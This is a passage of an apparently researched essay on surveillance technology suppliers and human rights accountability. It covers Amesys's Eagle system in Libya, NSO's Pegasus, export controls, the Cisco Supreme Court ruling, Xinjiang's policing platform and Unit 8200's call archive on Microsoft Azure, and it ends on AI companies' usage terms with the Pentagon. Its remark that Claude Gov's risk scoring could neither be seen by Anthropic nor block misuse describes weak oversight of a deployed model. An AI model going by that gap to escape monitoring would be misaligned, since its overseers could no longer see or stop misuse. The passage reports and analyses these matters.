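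Security agents arrested an accountant from Misrata at his office on 3 January 2011 and tortured him for three days until he gave them his email password. They had already read all his email, and they laughed as they showed him a stack of printouts. A student in Tripoli had to listen to recordings of her own Skype calls and explain who was behind her contacts' usernames. She spent three months in Abu Salim prison, where she saw guards execute prisoners in the yard. A civil servant from Benghazi survived because an agent who said he had orders to kill him let him go.

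This testimony ties surveillance to particular victims more closely than most of the evidence from Guatemala or South Africa does, but it has two weaknesses. Interrogators also had phone recordings and text messages, and Libya had bought telephone monitoring equipment from other suppliers, including the South African firm VASTech. The date when Eagle came into use is also disputed. The trainer quoted by *Le Figaro* put it in July 2008, whereas Mediapart found that technical faults delayed it until September 2010, which would be slightly too late for Mehiri's email. On either date, Eagle was in use before the five arrests. Libya's security services had tortured dissidents for decades without Eagle, but the printouts helped them to choose whom to arrest and to press detainees for other names.

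### The French prosecution

FIDH and its French member organisation filed a criminal complaint in October 2011, accusing Amesys of complicity in torture. The Paris prosecutors tried to stop the case, arguing that selling equipment to a state could not in itself amount to complicity in crimes the state committed with it. An investigating judge disagreed and opened an inquiry in May 2012, and an appeal court upheld her decision in January 2013.

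More than 14 years after the complaint, the case has not gone to trial. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* records that new documents from Gaddafi's security services surfaced in 2016, but that the judges charged no one until June and July 2021, when they charged the company, two executives and two employees. In November 2022 the appeal court upheld the charges against Amesys and the executives and dropped those against the employees. According to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026*, the investigation is finished and a judge has to decide whether to send the case to trial or dismiss it.

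A second inquiry concerns Egypt. FIDH complained in 2017 that Amesys's successor, Nexa Technologies, had sold surveillance equipment to Abdel Fattah al-Sisi's government in 2014. Judges charged Nexa and its managers too, but TRIAL International (2023) reports that the charges were dismissed. The investigation continued, and TRIAL International (2024) reports that a key witness had since given evidence.

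### NSO Group's promises

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over a phone. Its operator can read messages, including encrypted ones, and switch on the microphone and camera. NSO is a good test of contract terms because it made more promises in writing than most of its competitors:

- It sells only to state intelligence and police agencies, and Israel's defence ministry has to license each export.
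- Customers agree to use Pegasus only to prevent or investigate terrorism and serious crime.
- Under a human rights policy of September 2019, NSO reviews customers before a sale, investigates complaints and can suspend the service.
- Customers must hand over their system logs if NSO investigates them.
- A technical block keeps most customers from targeting American phone numbers.

Researchers found abuses well before the 2019 policy. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, caught an attempt to infect the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates who later went to prison. In 2017 it found Pegasus infection links in messages sent to Mexican journalists, lawyers and campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used its service to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones in two weeks, at least 100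 of them belonging to journalists, activists and other members of civil society.

The largest disclosure came in July 2021, when Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected. At least 180 belonged to journalists. NSO answered that the reporting rested on "wrong assumptions" and "uncorroborated theories", and that its work saved lives. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was infected, but Amnesty International's technicians examined 67 of the phones and found successful Pegasus infections on 23 and attempted infections on 14 more. NSO's claim about saving lives has some support, since Mexican officials reportedly used Pegasus to help capture the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán.

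Several kinds of surveillance overlapped in Morocco. Amnesty found that the phone of the journalist Omar Radi was attacked as late as January 2020, four months after NSO published its policy. Police arrested him that July, and a court sentenced him to six years in prison. A former Moroccan agent told Forbidden Stories that the service had found nothing on Radi because he was so careful, and "that forced us to go further". Agents had already bugged his home and followed his mother and friends. El Hamamouchi (2021), himself on the list of people WhatsApp warned, reports that someone filmed the activist Fouad Abdelmoumni in his home with hidden cameras, without using Pegasus. The Moroccan services would clearly have pursued both men anyway. Pegasus gave the services another way to spy on them, and it could reach people abroad whom agents could not easily follow.

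### When NSO cut customers off

NSO did enforce its terms at times. In 2021 it reported that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, at a cost of more than $100 million. In later court filings the number was ten. Its clearest success was in the case of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed. In August 2020 NSO learned that someone might have used Pegasus against her and her lawyers during a custody case in London. It had an adviser warn them and then ended the contract. It also extended its technical block to British numbers. The English High Court later found that the Sheikh's agents had hacked their phones.

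The princess had well-known lawyers and a case before a foreign court, and dissidents rarely got the same response. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, NSO suspended service to its Saudi customer, but the *New York Times* reported that it restored the service within a year, with the Israeli government's encouragement. Citizen Lab had found Pegasus on the phone of one of Khashoggi's friends, though nobody has shown that it helped the killers. The technical blocks also had gaps. In 2021 Pegasus infected the phones of American diplomats working in Uganda, who were using Ugandan numbers.

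NSO says it cannot see whom its customers target and so depends on outside complaints. That would make most of its terms unenforceable, because victims of secret surveillance don't know to complain. But according to testimony in WhatsApp's lawsuit, a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's own system carried out the remaining steps, which weakens the excuse. Intellexa, a rival firm, seems to have had even better access. Common Dreams cites leaked training videos indicating that Intellexa staff could log in remotely to government customers' systems. A supplier with that much control could check samples of targets, or refuse certain kinds, if it were willing to lose the sales.

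### The WhatsApp verdict and NSO's new owners

WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019 under computer-crime law and its own terms of service, which forbid users to hack the platform, so it did not have to prove that anyone's human rights had been violated. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it served, but the courts rejected this, and in December 2024 the judge found NSO liable. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it punitive damages. The people whose phones NSO had infected received nothing from the case. That October the judge reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed, warning that the ban could put it out of business.

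Also in October 2025, NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of the company. The film producer Robert Simonds led the group, and David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman. NSO remains based in Israel and subject to Israeli export licences. The new owners wanted access to the American market, but at the start of 2026 NSO was still on the US government's trade blacklist. Its transparency report that January, unlike earlier ones, gave no figures for customers it had rejected or cut off.

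### What export controls achieved

Amesys did not need a licence to sell Eagle. French investigators established that Eagle did not legally count as a weapon and that, because it was going abroad, it did not need approval as interception equipment. Just Security's *The Sarkozy-Gaddafi Trial Exposes Corruption’s Devastating Effect on Libyans* (2025) argues that because of this gap, French regulators largely failed to notice the negotiations, although Mediapart found that the French authorities had supported the sale. Governments have since introduced four main controls.

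| Control | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement, 2013 | Exports of internet monitoring systems and of tools for delivering and running spyware | Each country decides whom to license |
| EU dual-use regulation, 2021 | Also unlisted surveillance products that the buyer may use for repression | Someone has to know or suspect the buyer's purpose |
| US Entity List, used against NSO since 2021 | Exports of American goods and technology to a named company | The company can still sell its own products |
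| US executive order on commercial spyware, 2023 | American agencies' use of spyware that threatens security or that foreign governments have abused | Agencies judge the risks themselves |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among some forty states on which weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military or police uses) need an export licence. France proposed the entry on internet monitoring after the Amesys affair. It covers only systems that work on a national scale, extract and index content, search by personal identifiers and map people's relationships, so a product that lacks one of these features can escape control. The entry on spyware, by contrast, was too broad. Security researchers feared it would stop them from sharing information about software flaws across borders, and the members had to narrow it in 2017.

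A licence requirement also achieves little if the government wants the sale. Israel licensed Pegasus exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates while it was seeking better relations with both. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had allowed exports of Intellexa's spyware to Madagascar, although the EU's stricter regulation already applied. Germany, by contrast, blocked the export of surveillance technology to Turkey in 2014, according to FIDH. Munich prosecutors later investigated FinFisher, a spyware maker, for allegedly supplying Turkey without a licence. FinFisher went bankrupt in 2022, and the prosecutors charged four of its former managers the following year.

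The US Entity List seems to have hurt NSO more than export licensing had. The Commerce Department added the company to the list in November 2021 because its tools had helped foreign governments target journalists, activists and officials. Within weeks Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37, leaving out Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. NSO struggled with its debts and dismissed staff, though it survived. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris gave up a plan to buy its technology after the White House objected. The effects of the listing are hard to separate from those of the Pegasus revelations a few months earlier, which also deterred lenders and customers.

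The 2023 order, signed by President Biden, uses the government's power as a buyer and does not stop American companies from selling spyware to other states. It also leaves room for judgment. Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a contract with the Israeli spyware company Paragon in 2024, and the Biden administration paused it to check whether it complied with the order. The Trump administration lifted the pause in August 2025. Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy in February 2025, after WhatsApp warned an Italian journalist and several activists of an attack on their phones. Paragon responded more quickly than NSO had in most cases, but as before, someone outside the company had found the problem first.

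### Suing suppliers for what their customers did

For decades, the main way to sue a supplier in the United States was the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over wrongs that violate international law. Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when an appeals court let a Paraguayan family sue a policeman for torturing their relative to death. Lawyers then began to sue companies for aiding and abetting such crimes.

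In 2002, South Africans sued IBM and other companies over apartheid, including Fujitsu as ICL's successor. They claimed that IBM had designed and supplied the systems the government used to classify people by race and strip Black South Africans of their citizenship. An appeals court in New York rejected the claim against IBM in 2015. The judges required proof that IBM had acted with the purpose of helping the abuse, and held that knowing how its customer might use the system was not enough. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

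Most cases against suppliers depend on whether the court requires proof of purpose or only of knowledge. A company usually sells for profit and does not care what happens afterwards, so a purpose test excuses nearly all of them. A knowledge test makes many more liable, perhaps including firms that sold ordinary equipment to a government with a bad reputation. France's highest court chose the knowledge test in 2021, in a case about complicity in crimes against humanity, and a federal appeals court in California did the same in 2023, in a case against Cisco, the American maker of network equipment.

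Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued Cisco in 2011, alleging that it had designed much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that the Chinese authorities used to identify them online and then detain and torture them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out the allegations in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs said that Chinese engineers lacked the skill to build the system, that Cisco's marketing promised to help with the campaign against Falun Gong, and that its staff in California customised the product for that purpose. If true, this is far worse than selling standard routers. Cisco has always denied it and said that it sold China the same equipment it sold to everyone else. No court ever tested the evidence, because the case never got past the question of whether the plaintiffs could sue.

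On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion for the majority goes roughly as follows:

1. The Alien Tort Statute gives courts jurisdiction, but does not itself give anyone a right to sue.
2. In 2004 the Court had left judges a little room to create such rights for clear violations of international law, if it was prudent to do so.
3. Under its more recent decisions, a single good reason to think Congress might hesitate is enough to stop them.
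4. There is always such a reason in these cases, because they require American judges to examine the conduct of foreign governments. Congress had also passed its own law on torture.
5. Judges may therefore create no new rights under the statute, and there can be no liability for aiding a violation that nobody can sue over.

The vote on this point was six to three. One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The Court held that the word does not cover people who merely help the torturer. Two of the three dissenters accepted that result, so only Sotomayor would have let the claim go ahead.

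The ruling has a respectable constitutional argument behind it, since Congress can make suppliers liable whenever it wants. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which had backed Cisco, welcomed the end of "massive liability" for what others do overseas. The majority noted that some companies had paid millions to settle such suits. It also suggested that Congress, the president or "other international actors" might provide redress, but the plaintiffs have little prospect of that. A former American ambassador for war crimes issues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that federal law now offers no effective way to examine the claims against Cisco. Cope (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability*, writes that only new legislation could bring such suits back.

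The Cisco ruling may also affect claims other than aiding and abetting. In 2024 a jury ordered CACI, an American contractor, to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. Three weeks after the ruling, CACI (2026) told an appeals court that courts may no longer recognise claims under the statute, except perhaps for piracy and two old offences concerning diplomats and safe passage.

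Some surveillance victims can still sue under computer-crime law, which the ruling does not affect. Journalists from the Salvadoran news site *El Faro* have used it to sue NSO over Pegasus infections, and an appeals court revived their case in July 2025. That law helps people whose phones were hacked by a company's software, but it would not have helped a Libyan whose emails Eagle copied from the network, or anyone classified by a computer in Pretoria.

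## Automated analysis of whole populations, 2016 to 2025

Most of the regimes and agencies described so far lacked the staff to read everything they could collect. Typists in The Hague spent months copying a card index, and the NSA could not search its telegrams by content until they arrived on magnetic tape. If software does the reading, a government might watch everybody instead of a few thousand suspects. Two recent systems have moved toward this: a police platform in Xinjiang, China, and an archive of phone calls that Israeli military intelligence kept on Microsoft's servers.

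### The Stasi's staff and informers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual measure of what a police state can do without automation. In 1989 it employed about 91,000 people in a country of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimates that it also had about 189,000 informers, one for every 87 inhabitants. Another historian, Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, thinks this count is too high and puts the number near 110,000.

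Even with its many helpers, the Stasi could follow only some people closely. Its postal department had roughly 2,200 staff, who by most accounts opened around 90,000 letters a day, or about 40 each. Case officers had to write up what informers told them, and clerks had to index the reports before anyone could find them. At the end of 1988, the Stasi's lists of people to arrest, intern or watch in an emergency held nearly 86,000 names, about one East German in 190.

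More staff would probably not have saved the regime. In June 1989 the Stasi reported that about 2,500 people were active in opposition groups and considered only 60 of them the hard core. Four months later some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew the dissidents well but had no good way to tell how many ordinary citizens would join them once they were less afraid.

### How the Xinjiang platform works

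About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. From late 2016 the authorities there detained up to a million people in "political education" camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible. The government calls the campaign counterterrorism. It followed serious attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi.

The police in Xinjiang use a central database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how the platform works, based on the phone app that connects officers to it. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered it. The researchers had no password, so they could study the app's screens and code but not the central system.

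The platform draws on several kinds of data, which it links to a person's identity card number:

- Street cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that record the identifiers of nearby phones and computers.
- Checkpoints, some of which secretly read the identifiers of the phones that people carry through them.
- Petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries.
- Officials who visit homes and enter details such as height, blood type, car colour, religious practice, bank account and relatives. They also record whether a person uses any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp.

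When the platform flags something as unusual, it sends an officer an "investigative mission". Much of it seems to run on simple "if A, then B" rules, and Human Rights Watch doubts that it is as sophisticated as the authorities have advertised.

| What triggers an alert | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Whether the cause is building work, new appliances, farming or tools with no normal domestic use |
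| Someone other than the registered owner buys petrol for a car | How the driver and the owner are connected |
| A phone, identity card or vehicle drops out of the records | Where it went and why |
| Someone stays abroad "too long" | The reason for the trip and the person's foreign contacts |
| A relative opens a new phone account | Why the relative wanted it |

The officer picks an explanation from a menu, often adds details of relatives and bank accounts, and says whether the police should investigate further. If a checkpoint recognises someone on a watch list, the instruction may be to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. The platform also lists people for officials to consider detaining. An official slogan encourages them to detain liberally: people "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

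Former residents described how phone checks could lead to detention. Officials asked one woman's husband why he had WhatsApp on his phone. He said it had come with the phone, and she sent a receipt as they requested, but they soon took him to a camp. In another family, the authorities detained a mother and son because the mother had used the son's identity card to buy a SIM card and call her daughter abroad. Neither account proves that the platform flagged these people, but both involve behaviour that its rules treat as suspicious and that is not a crime under Chinese law.

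All this took a great deal of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit people at home and watch them. If all had served at once, there would have been one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims, close to the Stasi's ratio of one staff member or informer for every 59 East Germans. One official lamented that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that "their eyes are so tired and reddened".

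The software's main contribution was to direct these people. It assigned them people to question and questions to ask, recorded their location when they filed a report, and scored their work. The authorities also detained officials they suspected of disloyalty. In some of the older cases, a clerk or an officer could quietly do less than he was told, as René Carmille may have done with the French census forms. Such acts had been among the few safeguards that worked inside a repressive state, and a system that monitors its own users makes them much harder.

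### Foreign suppliers in Xinjiang

A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform, and another company in the group developed the app. Foreign companies mostly provided parts or related equipment. Thermo Fisher, an American maker of laboratory instruments, sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police while they were collecting samples from residents aged 12 to 65. It stopped selling them in the region in 2019. In 2021 the *New York Times* found from Chinese contracts that the police were still buying the company's equipment through resellers, much as South African ministries had kept getting film from Polaroid's distributor.

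In 2020 the same newspaper reported that a computing centre in Urumqi used Intel and Nvidia chips to process surveillance footage. Both companies said they had not known of this use. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported, based partly on leaked emails, that a Chinese company that had been an agent for IBM sold the Xinjiang police IBM's i2 software, which maps connections between people. The company later copied the software for a predictive policing system used in the region. IBM said it had ended its relationship with the agent in 2014.

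China had its own large surveillance industry and would almost certainly have built a system like this without foreign help. But foreign chips were harder to replace than the other foreign products, and foreign software gave a Chinese company something to copy, so these products may have improved the system or made it available sooner. The platform had already been running for years when, in October 2019, the US government put 28 organisations on its trade blacklist over Xinjiang, including police bureaus and eight technology companies.

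### Studies of digital surveillance and unrest

Two studies of other parts of China suggest that digital surveillance does help a government control its opponents. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the months after unrest.

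Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder, because places that expect protests also buy more cameras. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on the police. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. Companies that won these contracts also benefited, releasing roughly 50% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and becoming more likely to export.

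The main weakness is that the record of unrest comes from news reports. A local government that invests in cameras may also become better at keeping protests out of the news, and the weather comparison cannot fully separate that effect from a real drop in protests.

The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone content, for example by paying for public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties that installed digital surveillance systems at different times. After installing the systems, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

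The comparison assumes that the counties would otherwise have developed similarly, which may be wrong if officials first installed the systems where they expected trouble. If Xu is right, though, more precise repression harms many people who are never arrested, which challenges the common defence that better targeting spares the innocent.

### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that these tools are much weaker than rulers and vendors claim. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. If the police set it low, they flag many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Better software can ease this trade-off but cannot remove it, because opponents are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid notice, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors.

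In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 5,000 are real targets. A system finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 0.90 × 5,000 = 4,500 targets and 0.01 × 9,995,000 = 99,950 other people, 104,450 in all. Because targets are so rare, only about 4% of the people flagged are real targets. A stricter threshold would flag fewer people but miss more targets.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
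|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 4,500 (90%) | 3,000 (60%) |
| Other people flagged | 99,950 (1%) | 9,995 (0.1%) |
| Total flagged | 104,450 | 12,995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4.3% | 23% |
| Targets missed | 500 | 2,000 |

A service that has to justify every arrest to a judge could not act on the first list alone, but a repressive government might be satisfied with it. The list still saves a lot of work, since one in 23 people on it is a target, compared with one in 2,000 in the whole population. A thousand officers who each handled five cases a week could question everyone on the list in about five months, whereas questioning the whole country would take them 38 years. The people wrongly flagged also suffer most of the harm from the list's mistakes, and their treatment frightens others into obedience. The government may not even care whether the people it questions are real targets.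 In Xinjiang the authorities suspected a whole population, so they wanted to question many of the people an outsider would call false alarms.

Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that the harm eventually reaches the government. Their main example is China's "health code", a phone app that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. Red could mean quarantine, and people had no workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their lost savings. Anger at the wider system of controls led to demonstrations in several cities that November, and within weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions, though it also detained some of the demonstrators.

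The health code affected nearly everyone, including the majority on whose acceptance the government depends. Xinjiang's platform mainly burdened minorities who had little power to hold the government accountable for its mistakes. The dilemma therefore does constrain governments, but much less when the people they wrongly suspect belong to a group they are willing to alienate.

The same article distinguishes between finding someone the police already know, which AI does well, and picking dangerous strangers out of a crowd, which it does poorly. That fits Iran, where street cameras could identify women without headscarves but could not prevent huge protests in January 2026, which the government put down with gunfire. For a known dissident, reliable identification is the more immediate danger. It would have made Condor's search for exiles in Buenos Aires easier, even if no computer could have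 predicted who would join the opposition.

### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Israel's Unit 8200, which had a 2009 agreement to receive raw intercepts from the NSA, went from recording suspects to recording a population. Yossi Sariel, the officer behind the change, was working in intelligence for the command responsible for the West Bank in 2015, when Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, carried out a series of stabbings. Sariel later wrote that traditional intelligence was helpless because an attacker might not know even a day beforehand what he was going to do. One of his officers described his approach as "tracking everyone, all the time".

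The unit built a system that scanned text messages for suspicious words and rated how dangerous each message was. Recordings of speech take up far more space than text, and the unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects, whom officers had to choose in advance. In late 2021 Sariel, by then the unit's commander, visited Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle to discuss moving secret data to Azure, the company's cloud service. The unit began storing calls on Azure in 2022.

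On 6 August 2025, a joint investigation by three news organisations revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit had been storing Palestinians' phone calls. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes an archive of millions of calls made by people in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's informal slogan was "a million calls an hour". According to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, it usually kept the calls for about a month and could keep them longer. An officer who became interested in someone could therefore listen to calls that person had made before anyone suspected them.

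Sources in the unit said officers had used the archive to research bombing targets in Gaza. Before an airstrike on a person in a crowded area, they would examine the calls of people nearby. This may have been meant to protect those people, but the published accounts do not say whether it ever stopped a strike. In the West Bank, some sources said, the archive helped the army blackmail and detain people. One officer told the reporters that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive was where "they find the excuse". He thought almost nobody in the territories was still "clean". A month of anyone's calls is likely to contain something usable, so officials can use such an archive to justify an arrest they have already decided on.

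Several of the same sources insisted that the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives, which is believable for plots that people discussed by phone. The archive did not prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, in which nearly 1,200 people died, and critics in Israel blamed Sariel for preferring exciting technology to older methods. He resigned in 2024. Both the claimed rescues and the alleged harms rest largely on the accounts of anonymous officers, without names that outsiders could check. Still, the officers who described abuses were talking about their own unit and had little to gain from inventing them.

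### What Microsoft knew

According to Microsoft's records of the 2021 meeting, Sariel spoke of "sensitive workloads" and apparently did not mention Palestinian phone calls. The company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested starting with some of the unit's data and gradually moving towards 70% of it. Microsoft says Nadella joined only for the last ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. It denies that he personally supported the project.

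Employees lower down seem to have known more. Company documents suggest that engineers, who were in daily contact with Unit 8200, understood that the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Some of Microsoft's staff in Israel had served in the unit. An intelligence source said the staff were not supposed to learn exactly what the project was, "but you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Executives expected the project to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

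Microsoft maintains that it was never aware of the surveillance of civilians, and the evidence does not prove that its senior managers were. But the company knew that a signals intelligence agency had run out of space for audio recordings, and it was well known that the agency spied on Palestinians. By the standard of what a supplier ought to have known, Microsoft should have asked who had been recorded. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry had already warned that laws in France and Germany, which require companies to look for human rights violations in their supply chains, could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

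Whether the unit needed Microsoft is less certain. Some sources said the military lacked the storage and computing power, while another said buying servers would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Azure. Microsoft probably let the archive grow faster than it otherwise would have.

### Two reviews and a partial cut-off

Microsoft had already investigated once. In a statement that May, it said it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). It said it had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms or used its products to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

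After the August reports, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial records, emails and internal documents, but did not open the customer's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He announced that Microsoft had disabled specific storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry, and based the decision on Microsoft's rule against providing technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

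The Israeli army had said in August that Microsoft was not storing or processing data with it. Microsoft's findings made that hard to believe.

Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promise of privacy. That lack of access explains only part of the failure in May. Some of the business records that supported the September story must already have existed then, but the first review had looked mainly for harm in Gaza. The company examined what the ministry was storing in Europe only after a more precise accusation.

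The cut-off was still unusual, because a large supplier stopped serving an intelligence agency of a close American ally during a war. It could do so at once because the product ran on its own computers, whereas Amesys had no such control over Eagle once the equipment was in Tripoli. The supplier's employees had been protesting for months, and 60 investors had asked in July for better checks on how customers used its products, so managers were already under pressure when the newspaper reports appeared.

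### What happened to the data

The recorded calls were gone by the time Microsoft acted. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner, says the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit apparently moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the first articles. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to questions, and no public evidence confirms that the recordings went there or that anyone deleted them.

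In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing of ‘illegal’* (2025) describes screenshots from Microsoft employees that supposedly show the company raising the ministry's storage limits, which let the ministry move a huge amount of data quickly. The transfer allegedly began on 7 August, more than a week before Microsoft opened its second review. The council accuses the company of helping to move evidence out of European authorities' reach.

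Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that the transfer was this customer's choice and that it did not impede the investigation. The last point holds because the investigation did not cover the recordings, but the transfer would impede a regulator who wanted to examine them. The increase in storage limits may have been a routine response to a customer's request, and the screenshots alone do not show why somebody approved it. The regulator said it was assessing the complaint.

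Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. The company still provides the defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It promised stricter human rights checks before signing national security contracts, regular reviews when a project or the political situation changes, better guidance for staff and a channel for anonymous reports. It will also re-examine how it handles employees with security clearances from other countries. This could be important because an employee bound by a foreign government's secrecy rules may be unable to tell the company what its product is used for. None of these changes covers the recordings the unit took with it.

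## AI companies' usage terms and the dispute with the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Less than four months later, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its officials to include a right to "any lawful use" in every AI contract. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, would not drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans, and the department blacklisted it. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the blacklisting was legal, though both accept that the department may choose other suppliers.

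### From refusing military work to setting conditions

Some technology companies once tried to keep their AI away from the military altogether. When Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes (Fortune, 2024). In 2018 Google's employees protested its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon drone program. Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google never specified the norms, but the pledge covered people everywhere.

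The leading companies loosened such limits within about a year:

- In January 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. It kept a ban on developing weapons.
- In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions for selected government agencies, which could now use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military action. It kept its bans on domestic surveillance, censorship, weapons design and malicious cyber operations.
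- In February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Its new principles promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Two of its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security.

Anthropic's exceptions grew, and by January 2026 its terms for Pentagon users also permitted offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The source is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which is the fullest public account of the company's government work.

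### Whom the rules protect

AI companies publish general rules for all customers and negotiate separate terms with governments. The general rules mostly protect people of any nationality, while the government terms that have become public protect Americans.

| Company | General rule on surveillance | Known terms for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No tracking of people's location or communications without their consent, and no predictive policing (2025 policy) | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare |
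| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling of people without authorisation, and no intelligence use without OpenAI's approval (October 2025 policy) | All lawful purposes, but no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent (December 2024 policy) | Full terms not public |
| Microsoft | No mass surveillance of civilians, and no persistent tracking of a person without valid consent | Full terms not public |
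| xAI | Users must obey the law and respect privacy, with no specific rule on state surveillance (2025 policy) | Full terms not public |

The difference arises because foreign intelligence work consists largely of watching foreigners without their consent, so no company can sell to a signals intelligence agency and also apply its general policy. Anthropic's 2024 exceptions openly permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and kept the ban on domestic surveillance. A company could permit foreign intelligence work and still forbid its use against, for example, peaceful opponents of a partner government, but neither of Anthropic's two remaining limits did so.

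The usage terms were also hard to enforce. According to Lin's order, the usage policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see what the department did with the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the scoring could not block anything. Anthropic's ban therefore resembled a caveat attached to shared intelligence, and the company would probably learn of a breach only through a leak.

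### The contracts of July 2025

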